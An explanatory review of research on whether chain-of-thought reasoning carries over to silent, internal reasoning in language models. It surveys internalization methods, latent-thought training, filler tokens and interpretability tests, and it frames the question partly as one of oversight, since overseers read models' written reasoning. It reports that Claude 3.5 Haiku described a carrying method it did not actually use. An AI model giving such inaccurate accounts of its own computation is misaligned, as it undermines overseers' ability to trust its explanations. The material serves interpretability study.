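# Does reasoning learned in writing carry over to silent reasoning in language models, and how can one tell?

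## Visible reasoning, hidden reasoning and what would count as transfer

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They solve many problems more reliably when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. Developers now train models on a lot of this writing. Some of it is self-verification, where a model reaches a result and then checks it, for instance by working backwards. A "scaffold" is anything in the training data, prompt or template that makes a model write out steps or checks.

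Writing out reasoning takes time and money, so models that do well without it would be useful. People who oversee AI systems also rely partly on reading what models write, so they need to know what a model does when it writes nothing. Suppose a model has learned to write out its steps and checks, but now has to answer immediately. It might carry out the same steps and checks internally, reach the answer some other way, or just do worse.

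Implicit chain-of-thought is multi-step computation that stays inside the model. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes visible and hidden reasoning as the same two-stage process. The model produces a trace from the question, then an answer from the question and the trace. The reasoning is explicit if the trace is text and implicit if it is a series of internal states. But every model passes through internal states on its way to an answer, even a model that has memorized the answer. Only experiments can show what those states contain and whether the answer depends on them.

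### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

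In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the equals sign of "17 + 26 =", for example, a head can retrieve information about the 17. A small feed-forward network then transforms the hidden state at each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model makes one forward pass for each token it writes, appending the new token to the text before the next pass.

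Within a pass, information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but not back down. Layer 1 therefore can't use what layer 32 has computed unless the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom layer in the next pass. When a model writes "carry 1", the carry becomes an input, and all the layers are available again for the next step. Written steps thus give the model extra serial computation, meaning operations that must happen in order because each needs the previous result.

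*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves this for idealized transformers. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a transformer that answers without CoT can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input. With T written steps, and hidden states that grow slowly with input length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could compute and doesn't establish whether training would find that setting.

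*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts numbers on the limit for real models. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is at most 4,490 in the smallest version examined and 11,662 in the largest. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so making a prompt a hundred times longer adds only about 130 operations.

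These are upper bounds, and a trained model may use far less, but they suggest where transfer is possible. Adding two small numbers and checking the result takes a few steps, and the architecture allows a model to do all of them in one pass. But if every line of a derivation depends on the previous one, then past some length a model that writes nothing cannot follow it line by line, and must find a shorter method or fail.

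### Four conditions that all pass for "no scaffold"

Experimenters describe quite different set-ups as removing the written reasoning, and it is easy to mistake reasoning that a model wrote down for hidden reasoning.

In the mildest set-up, the experimenter drops any instruction to check but lets the model write freely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) presents addition problems with a "Free CoT" prompt, which requests step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A model that has learned to write checks can do so here unasked. If it does, the habit persists without the instruction, but the model is still checking in writing rather than silently.

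Other experiments switch off the thinking block. Many recent reasoning models write a long "thinking" passage, full of false starts and second looks, and then a cleaner solution. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), developers can prevent the thinking in Qwen3 models by placing an empty block in the template. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did much the same to a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, filling the block with one sentence saying that the thinking was over. The model still wrote a worked solution. On a set of competition problems with a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3 this way and 28.9 with thinking on. But 700 tokens is several hundred words of working, so the result compares two styles of written reasoning. Further training can blur the distinction between the two styles. In *The Thinking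 Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), models trained with thinking off produced longer replies with more words like "wait".

Silent answering is the strict condition: the model must give its answer at once. Dalton's "Answer Only" prompt asks for this but cannot enforce it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) went further in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, which tested 13 models. They disabled the models' reasoning setting, showed solved examples that gave only the answers, and started each reply for the model with the word "Answer:". Even then, a model gets several passes if its answer is several tokens long, so short answers make a cleaner test.

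In the last condition, the question and the answer are separated by something a reader can learn nothing from. This may be filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, or a series of latent thoughts, which are hidden-state vectors that the system feeds back into the model in place of written tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), it raised the open model DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

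Filler and latent thoughts add different things to a model's computation, though experimenters often treat them alike. The experimenter usually fixes the filler in advance, so no result from a late layer is fed back into the first layer. The model gains more positions to compute in parallel but no extra depth. A latent thought does feed a late result back into the first layer, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the longest possible hidden computation then grows in proportion to the number of latent thoughts. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats latent thoughts as another way to add sequential steps without language.

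Brauer and colleagues' readings of the hidden states are consistent with this. With 25 dots as filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without dots, but spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. In this case, answering with filler resembled ordinary silent answering more than written reasoning.

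Filler can improve answers without extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues point out that inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so that gain cannot have come from the filler processing the question.

### A formal definition of internalization

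Internalization is a change of weights after which a model produces, in fewer steps, the answer it used to reach by a longer written procedure. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, make this exact. Write h_θ for a model with weights θ, which takes a text x and returns the next token. Write P(h_θ) for a procedure that calls this model repeatedly without altering its weights. For CoT, the procedure runs the model on x, appends the token it returns, runs it again, and after T rounds keeps only the last token. New weights θ′, different from θ, internalize the procedure if two things hold for every input x:

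h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x)

Time of h_θ′ on x < Time of P(h_θ) on x

For CoT, the condition on time is met automatically. If one pass over n tokens takes time r(n), the new model takes r(n), while the old procedure takes at least r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1). Only the condition in the first line is hard to meet.

That line requires the new model to match the old model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the written procedure gets 58 + 67 wrong, the new weights have to produce the same wrong answer. Matching on "every input" is also a strict requirement, and the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on sequential tasks fall short of it on unfamiliar inputs. Their appendix offers a looser version, in which the new model's average error on a chosen distribution of problems must be within a small margin ε of the old procedure's. A new model can meet this requirement while making entirely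 different mistakes. Suppose the old procedure fails on every sum ending in 3 and the new model on every sum ending in 7. If the two kinds of sum are equally common, the average errors match.

More importantly, both versions of the definition specify the outputs and speed but not how the new weights compute the answer. In prose, Tsilivis and colleagues describe a network that "implements the same procedure in far fewer steps", but their formula doesn't require the procedure to be the same. They recognize this, and note that a transformer could keep a running total over T inputs either by performing the T written steps one after another in successive layers or by using a parallel method that needs only about log T layers. Both would satisfy the definition, as would an enormous lookup table, if one fitted into the weights.

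### Answer, procedure and checking

It helps, then, to separate three claims that "the reasoning has moved inside" can run together.

*Answer transfer* is the claim that the model still gives the right answer when it must answer silently. *Procedure transfer* is the claim that it does so through an internal version of the written steps, so that its hidden states contain the intermediate results and the answer depends on them as the written procedure implies. *Checking transfer* is the claim that the model tests its result internally and that the outcome affects its output. Each successive claim requires more to be true of the model's internal workings, but checking transfer can occur without procedure transfer. A model could in principle add by some unfamiliar method and still check the sum by subtraction.

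A model can get the right answer without using the standard procedure, even when it says it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1.

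A probe, one of three tools that recur in work on these claims, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one piece of information in hidden states, such as whether a calculation involves a carry. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and convert it into a probability.

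Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a model, or removing a reasoning step, to see what the model can no longer do. If a model can still add but can no longer check its work after a few attention heads are zeroed, then its checking depended on those heads.

Activation patching tests whether hidden states cause a behaviour by replacing them with hidden states from another run. In a similar intervention, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

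### One sum, with a mistake planted in it

For 17 + 26, the written procedure is to add 7 + 6 = 13, write 3 and carry 1, then add 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, giving 43. The written check is 43 − 26 = 17, the first number in the problem. All three claims predict the output 43 on the untouched problem, so accuracy on untouched problems, however high, cannot distinguish between them.

Now suppose the experimenter supplies a first line of working for 17 + 26 that contains a mistake, "7 + 6 = 13, write 3 and carry 0", and then cuts off any further written reasoning by making the model answer immediately, a method known as forced answering. Answer transfer implies nothing about this case, since it concerns the model's unaided answers to clean questions. If the procedure has transferred, the model should use the planted carry, calculate 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for the tens digit, and answer 33. That wrong answer would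 be evidence of transfer, because it would show that the model carries out the remaining steps using the intermediate result. If checking has transferred, the model should find that 33 − 26 is 7 rather than 17, and correct the answer or at least flag it.

Planting a mistake in a line of text reintroduces some writing, so a fully silent test has to plant it in the hidden states. The experimenter could run the model on 51 + 32, where the units also make 3 but nothing carries, and patch the hidden states that seem to hold the carry into the run on 17 + 26. If the model uses those states as the carry, its output should change from 43 to 33. If the output changes to 83, the patch has brought over the whole of the other answer. Dalton applied a similar standard to Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, patching just before the model wrote out the column concerned. Probes could read the carries, but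 in 64 controlled pairs the patch never produced the answer that the changed carry implied. Dalton allows that the patch may have gone in at the wrong place, but being able to read a carry from the hidden states does not establish that the model adds by carrying.

Checking is even harder to identify, because a model can reach the right answer despite a planted error without having checked anything. If it is given "carry 0" and answers 43, it may have checked the working and corrected it, or it may have ignored the planted line and added the numbers afresh. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics problems with an error planted in the working. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models reached the right final answer without correcting the error in the text, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. To rule out fresh solving,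 the researchers made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", and they concluded that the models do correct themselves silently. That opening encourages a model to rely on the working but doesn't force it to.

One could instead show the model a finished solution and ask whether it is valid. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models this way, using mistakes such as 5 + 8 = 16. The models often caught the mistakes, but they relied heavily on attention heads that check whether numbers in the solution match on the surface. They also formed the verdict in the middle layers, before the higher layers had finished computing the sum. Such a model can reject "17 + 26 = 43, so Jane has 33 apples" without doing arithmetic, because 43 and 33 differ. If both numbers are 33, a surface comparison finds no mismatch, but subtracting 26 from 33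 gives 7 rather than 17, which reveals the error.

Finally, a model may register a mistake without acting on it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that ranked a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one 95% of the time. Yet the models expressed nearly the same confidence in both, 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right, and four attempts to use the signal to repair errors all failed. The probe already reached 79% at the first step, when there was little to check, so it may partly be detecting how difficult the problem is. In the sum above, such a model's hidden states would mark 33 as doubtful but the model would still answer 33, which does not count as checking transfer under the definition given here.

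## Training methods that remove the written steps

One way to get a model to reason silently is to train it with written steps and then remove them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used several networks, including a teacher that wrote out its reasoning and an emulator that learned to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a single model while gradually deleting the written steps. They named the method stepwise internalization, and most later work on the subject uses or adapts it.

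### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Write x for the question, z_1, …, z_m for the tokens of written reasoning and y for the answer. At the stage where the first s reasoning tokens are gone, the loss is

L_s(θ) = −log P_θ(z_(s+1), …, z_m, y | x)

where P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the remaining text. With s = 0 this is ordinary training on written steps. As s grows, the model no longer has to predict the deleted tokens, but it can't look back at them either. Once s reaches m, all that remains is −log P_θ(y | x), which is exactly the loss for training on bare questions and answers from the start. The method ends with the same task as direct training, and only the weights with which the model arrives there are different.

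Deng and colleagues illustrate the stages with 12 × 34. They write all numbers backwards, units first, because this makes the digits easier to predict. The reasoning steps are the partial products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to the answer, 408.

| Stage | Question | Reasoning left in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
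| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (nothing) | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the 48 is no longer in the text, but the model still has to write 408. It can do that only if it accounts for the 48 in some other way.

Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens of written reasoning per epoch, or pass through the training data. The reasoning for a product of two nine-digit numbers runs to 246 tokens, so the deletions alone take about 31 passes through 808,000 problems. The process is also fragile. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which makes the optimizer's running statistics about earlier updates misleading, so they reset those statistics every time. About 2% of the time, they also deleted more tokens than scheduled to give the model early practice at the next stage. When they left out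 either precaution on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero and never properly recovered. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch also failed. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but only one learned the task.

Removing the written steps during training can work very well. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, learned to solve nine-digit multiplication with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. It got 0% when trained to answer directly, and 100% when trained to write out the steps, but writing them took about 11 times as long per answer. There are nearly 10^18 such problems, so the model can't have memorized them. On eleven-digit multiplication it still had to write some of the steps, but it scored over 70% and answered four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

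On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the gains were smaller. Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 51% after stepwise internalization, compared with 38% after direct training and 68% with written steps. For Microsoft's Phi-3, the figures were 31%, 28% and 74%, so stepwise internalization kept almost none of the benefit of written steps. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 19.0% with this method and 28.8% after direct training.

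The multiplication result is strong evidence of answer transfer, but it doesn't show what procedure the model uses. A 12-layer model cannot work through 246 tokens of reasoning at one token per layer, so it must either do many of the steps in parallel or use another method. The section on reading hidden states describes what researchers found when they later reverse-engineered a multiplication model of this kind. The result provides no evidence about self-verification, because the deleted text contains partial products but no checks. The other training data in this section contains no checks either.

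### Counters, permutations and shortcuts

Tsilivis and colleagues studied stepwise internalization on tasks simple enough that every intermediate step is known. In one family of tasks, the model keeps a running total modulo n, which is the remainder after dividing the total by n. Take n = 3, a starting value of 0 and the inputs 2, 1, 2, 2. The written reasoning lists the running values 2, 0, 2, 1, the last of which is the answer. Stepwise internalization deletes these values from the left, leaving "0 2 1", then "2 1", then "1". In another task, the model must find the result of a series of rearrangements of three objects. The order of the inputs matters in this task, so the model cannot simply add them up.

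Transformers with four layers were trained on sequences of 15, 20 and 25 inputs, with 30 random seeds for each configuration. A run counted as a success if it ended above 95% accuracy. Direct training failed. Training on written steps succeeded, including on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which draws its inputs differently from the training data. Internalization runs nearly always ended either with solid accuracy or at chance. Stepwise internalization often succeeded on inputs like those in training, but much less often on the OOD test.

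In a comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded when training deleted the written steps from the beginning, and none did when it deleted them from the end. Deng and colleagues saw a similar difference in multiplication. They suspect that a model can compute early steps anywhere along the question but has only a few positions left to compute the steps just before the answer. Tsilivis and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the model has to jump over a longer stretch of the sequence after each deletion. Deleting from the beginning keeps this jump at the same position in the text, while deleting from the end moves it at every stage. Neither group tested the two explanations against each other.

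If a network internalized the written steps by performing one per layer, a 25-step task would favour networks with many layers. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers on the counter modulo 7. They fixed the total size at about 5, 12 or 20 million parameters, so deeper networks were narrower. Width helped more than depth, and the 25-layer networks did badly. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the model spreads the steps across its width. The comparison is not decisive, because deep, narrow networks may just be harder to train, and training may have failed to find a step-by-step solution.

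The one-layer networks are better evidence. Some of them learned to count modulo 2 or modulo 3 without writing anything. Their training, however, used a different deletion schedule, which keeps every second running value, then every third, and so on, and the modulo 3 network was also very wide. A single layer cannot do a long series of additions in which each needs the previous result, so these networks cannot have been carrying out the written procedure.

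A network can find the answer without computing the running values 2, 0 and 2, because the answer depends only on the sum of the inputs. In the example above, 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Attention can collect all the inputs at once, and a feed-forward network can then convert their total into a remainder. This would be a shortcut, a way of reaching right answers on familiar inputs without carrying out the intended procedure. Tsilivis and colleagues did not establish that their networks work exactly like this, but it would explain both the one-layer successes and the poor out-of-distribution results.

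An example with 25 inputs modulo 3 shows why. In training, each input is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so the total averages 25. The OOD test favours larger inputs, so the total averages 40. Fewer than one training sequence in a thousand has a total that high, so a network that converts totals into remainders has had little training on such totals. A model that writes out every running value avoids this problem because it only ever adds two numbers smaller than 3. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect a similar cause, namely that the feed-forward network has to learn the remainder operation over many inputs at once. In the runs they plotted over time, OOD accuracy fell steadily as training removed more of the steps. Extra layers improved it for counting modulo 2, but the weakness persisted for modulo 3 and modulo 5.

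Networks also had more trouble internalizing counting modulo 11 and 13 than modulo 14, 15 and 16, even though all five are about equally easy to learn with written steps. How easily a model learns the written steps is therefore a poor guide to whether it can later do without them. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a transformer can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results, which takes a narrower network. It can't split a prime like 13 this way, and they conjecture that this is why primes are harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because the construction can't split 16 either.

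### Two proofs about parity

Two groups have proved, using the same task, that internalization can work. The model sees n bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a secret subset of k bits is odd or even. This is very hard to learn from questions and answers alone, because a guess at the subset that gets even one bit wrong predicts the answer no better than chance. Earlier work had shown that without intermediate steps, a model trained with gradient-based methods learns essentially nothing if the number of examples grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

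In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arrange the k secret bits in a tree. They pair up the bits and work out the parity of each pair, then pair up those results, and so on until one value is left, which is the answer. The written reasoning lists all these values. Training blanks out one level of the tree at a time, so it takes log₂(k) stages. For k = 16, that is 4 stages, compared with 15 if the values were deleted one at a time. They prove that a transformer with log₂(k) layers, trained this way, learns to give the answer in a single forward pass. It needs a polynomial number of examples, a little over n² per stage.

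The theorem relies on many assumptions. The size of the subset must be a power of two and grow in proportion to n, and the training data must give the correct value for every node in the tree. Much of the network is also set by hand. Fixed gates determine which layer computes which level of the tree, attention can only reach lower levels, and a fixed function combines each pair of bits. The model only has to learn which two earlier positions to combine at each node, and the training procedure helps by rounding the attention weights to whole numbers after every update. The blanked-out values still occupy positions, so the model has k − 1 blank tokens to work in before it answers, much like the filler described in the previous section.

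With n = 30 and k = 16, a four-layer network of this design reached 100% accuracy. Each layer's attention focused on exactly the two values that each node at its level of the tree combines. This is a clear case of procedure transfer, since the network computes the same intermediate values it used to write. But Huang and colleagues assigned each layer to a level before training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn this arrangement.

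Training can also remove the intermediate steps from the model's silent computation, as a theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues shows. Their simplified transformer has one layer, and its written reasoning gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, then of the first three. After training has removed these values one by one, the network provably gives the right answer on every possible input. It gives all the secret bits equal weight, adds them up and applies a fixed function that tells odd numbers from even ones.

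No test of the two networks' answers could show which one keeps the written procedure and which one replaces it. The one-layer network avoids the out-of-distribution problem because its odd-or-even function is built in. Tsilivis and colleagues think their trained counters did worse mainly because they had to learn the corresponding function from examples.

### Replacing steps with latent thoughts

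Stepwise internalization removes written steps without replacing them. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that replaces the steps with latent thoughts. At stage k of training, a fixed number of latent thoughts replaces each of the first k written steps.

In training on GSM8K, each of the first three stages replaces one written step with two latent thoughts. Suppose the written reasoning is 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34 and 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. At the first stage, two latent thoughts replace 12 × 3 = 36 and the other equations remain. By the third stage, six latent thoughts have replaced the first three equations, and only the last is still written. A final stage removes that equation without adding more thoughts, so the model goes straight from the six thoughts to the answer, 88.

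The loss covers only the remaining text, so the latent thoughts have no target of their own. Training improves them by backpropagating prediction errors from the later text. As Hao and colleagues point out, this trains a thought to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced.

With GPT-2, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for direct training and 42.9% for written reasoning. Training with six latent thoughts from the start, without the gradual schedule, gave 14.4%, so the extra computation alone did not improve on direct training. Keeping the schedule but removing the latent thoughts gave 21.6%, and replacing them with identical "pause" tokens gave 24.1%. Both the schedule and the latent thoughts therefore contribute on these problems.

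The results differ on ProsQA, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. Coconut scored 97.0%, well above the 77.5% for written reasoning, but the version with pause tokens scored 96.6% and the one with nothing in place of the steps scored 95.5%. The gradual removal of the text therefore explains nearly all of the gain, and a high score doesn't prove that a latent-thought model used its latent thoughts to reach the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests whether a model does so by intervening on its latent thoughts, a method that belongs with the later discussion of swapping internal parts.

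Longer problems should need more latent thoughts, but adding them can make training fail. Wei and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy generally rose as they went from one thought to four, then collapsed at five, falling as low as 12.5%. To see why, they translated the thoughts back into the nearest words and symbols. In the failed models, the thoughts had become nearly identical, held mostly numbers, and had lost almost all information about operators such as plus and minus, without which the numbers are little use. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which doesn't specify which thought should hold which step.

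Their remedy, SIM-CoT, adds a second network during training. This decoder receives a single latent thought z_k and has to write out the corresponding reasoning step s_k. The total loss is

L = λ_step · L_step + λ_lm · L_answer, where L_step = −Σ_k log P_φ(s_k | z_k)

Here φ stands for the decoder's weights, and the two λ's set how much each part counts. If a thought lacks the information for its step, the decoder fails, and training corrects the main model in response. The decoder is discarded after training, so answering takes no more computation than before.

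SIM-CoT raised Coconut's score with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning, and training stayed stable with eight latent thoughts. With larger models, it still scored below written reasoning. Wei and colleagues combined it with CODI, a method that trains a model's hidden states during latent reasoning to match those during written reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combination scored 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for CODI alone and 71.7% for written reasoning.

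Of the methods in this section, SIM-CoT most strongly encourages procedure transfer, because it trains each latent thought to encode the corresponding written step. But the loss only requires that a decoder can recover the step from the thought, so the main model could still reach its answer without using those steps.

### Training on shortened reasoning

Developers who want cheaper answers often shorten the reasoning in their training data instead of removing it. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of this shortening, using chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. The paper distinguishes three kinds of trace. Suppose the problem is to start at 1, multiply by 3, by 4 and by 2, and then subtract 1.

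| Trace | Written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3; 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 1; 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed, two operations per step | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12; 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit, two operations per step | 3 × 4 = 12; 1 − 1 = 0 |

A Composed trace shows every operation but leaves out some of the results. An Implicit trace also leaves out some operations. The model has to work out 1 × 3 and 12 × 2 silently, and their results first appear as the 3 in 3 × 4 and the first 1 in 1 − 1. "Implicit" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since the model still writes down half of its steps.

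Matsutani and colleagues trained eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 768,000 problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations, and tested them on problems with 32 to 104. The more operations they packed into each step, the more training a model needed to reach a given accuracy. They saw the same tendency when another model compressed written solutions to competition mathematics problems.

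Models trained on compressed traces also benefited more from varied data than models trained on explicit ones. Matsutani and colleagues compared training once on 384,000 different problems with training 64 times on 6,000 problems, which takes the same amount of computation. Repeating the 6,000 problems still improved models trained on Composed traces compared with a single pass, but it made models trained on Implicit traces worse. Matsutani and colleagues suspect that the Implicit models memorized the examples or became tied to particular lengths. This seems plausible, since an Implicit trace never shows where some of its numbers come from, and a model that has seen it dozens of times can simply recall them.

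They then tested whether a model that has learned to do two operations at once can still do one. After training on traces with two operations per step, models could solve longer problems with an even number of operations. When the number was odd, leaving a single operation over, accuracy fell to roughly 4%, about the level of guessing. If the models had carried over each operation in a form they could use separately, they should have managed the last one easily.

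Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach the correct final answer, largely fixed this. Matsutani and colleagues used problems with 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations and gave the models no new worked examples. The models' replies got longer and then shorter again, which suggests that they first split the pairs into single operations and later went back to pairs plus one single step. Since this training didn't show the models how to do the missing operation, they probably had the ability all along but had learned from the compressed traces a rigid habit of using it only in pairs.

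### Which tasks internalize well

GSM8K, the most common test for these methods, is not very demanding. Most of its problems take two to six steps, and a model that answers directly already gets a fair number right. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, an anonymous submission, compares it with multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices, a task where written steps matter more. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 52.4% on GSM8K, close to the 55.3% for written reasoning. For a product of three matrices, written reasoning scored 97.2%, CODI 23.5%, Coconut 5.7% and stepwise internalization 0%. With four matrices, written reasoning scored 60.5% and the other three methods scored 0%.

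Stepwise internalization succeeds on nine-digit multiplication but fails at multiplying three small matrices. This may be partly because the partial products in long multiplication don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel. In a chain of matrices, the second multiplication needs the complete result of the first. The submission suggests another reason, which is that training gives latent and silent models little guidance on intermediate results. It did not test SIM-CoT, which was designed to supply that guidance. The submission's set-up may also have contributed to the failure. It trained only a small set of added weights, and stepwise internalization with GPT-2 reached 3.6% on GSM8K, where Deng and colleagues had reported 30%.

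Still, the successful tasks all allow much of the work to be done in parallel, so a network doesn't have to follow the written order. This is true of multiplication, counting and parity, and even of the rearrangement task, where the order of the inputs matters. Three objects have only six possible arrangements, and a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results, finishing in a few layers. Tsilivis and colleagues speculate that operations that are easier to parallelize are also easier to internalize, but they have not tested this directly.

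A model that reasons silently may cope with new wording but fail once its calculation leaves the range it practised on. Wei and colleagues trained on GSM8K-style problems and tested on three other sets of word problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% with SIM-CoT and 62.6% with written reasoning. Two of the sets contain new problems without much harder arithmetic, and written reasoning scored 98.3% on one of them. The third uses much larger numbers, and there the model scored 16.3% with SIM-CoT and 16.5% with written reasoning. Internalized counters did much worse than written ones on their out-of-distribution test, which changes the quantity a silent model has to handle at once.

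Stepwise internalization can also damage a model's ability to return to written reasoning. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on a mix of full, shortened and missing reasoning, with a token in each prompt that gave the length of the answer. Depending on that token, the model could answer directly or write out every step. It did better on out-of-distribution inputs when it wrote out the steps, an improvement that the model trained by stepwise internalization could not recover.

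## Answering without written steps after ordinary step-by-step training

Developers train most models on written steps without gradually removing them. When such a model must answer without writing any steps, its score is hard to interpret because it may be recalling the answer from its training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts that no model can have seen and testing whether a model can combine them.

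### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 such cases. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city named Showing. A "two-hop" question, such as "What is the birthplace of Russ's spouse?", needs both facts. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the question to the answer.

For 450 of the cases, the training data contained the two facts separately, the two-hop question answered with a written step naming Hay, and the same question with only the answer "Showing". For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and Balesni and colleagues kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each item, which made 68,580 training examples (450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30). These include 13,500 two-hop answers with a written step, 13,500 without one, and every fact needed for the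 test.

Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o this way. All four learned the separate facts and did well on the held-out questions when they could write the bridge entity first, but they scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so these models gave the right city no more probability than a random one.

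The order of the layers might partly explain this. A transformer seems to store each fact in a few neighbouring layers. If Russ's marriage to Hay is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the model finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Order can't explain every failure, because about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the middle ones, then training all the layers on the two-hop questions. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

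Next, they tried to make the model find the bridge entity. Ordinary training on direct answers rewards only the final answer, so they added a second term to the loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss on the text, and c sets the weight of the new term. L_aux measures how badly the hidden state at layer 10, just after the words that describe the spouse, matches or predicts "Hay". L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the held-out questions. The model had apparently memorized the bridge entity for each training question instead of learning to look one up. Direct accuracy did not improve. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term rewards the model for finding Hay but not for using Hay in the second lookup.

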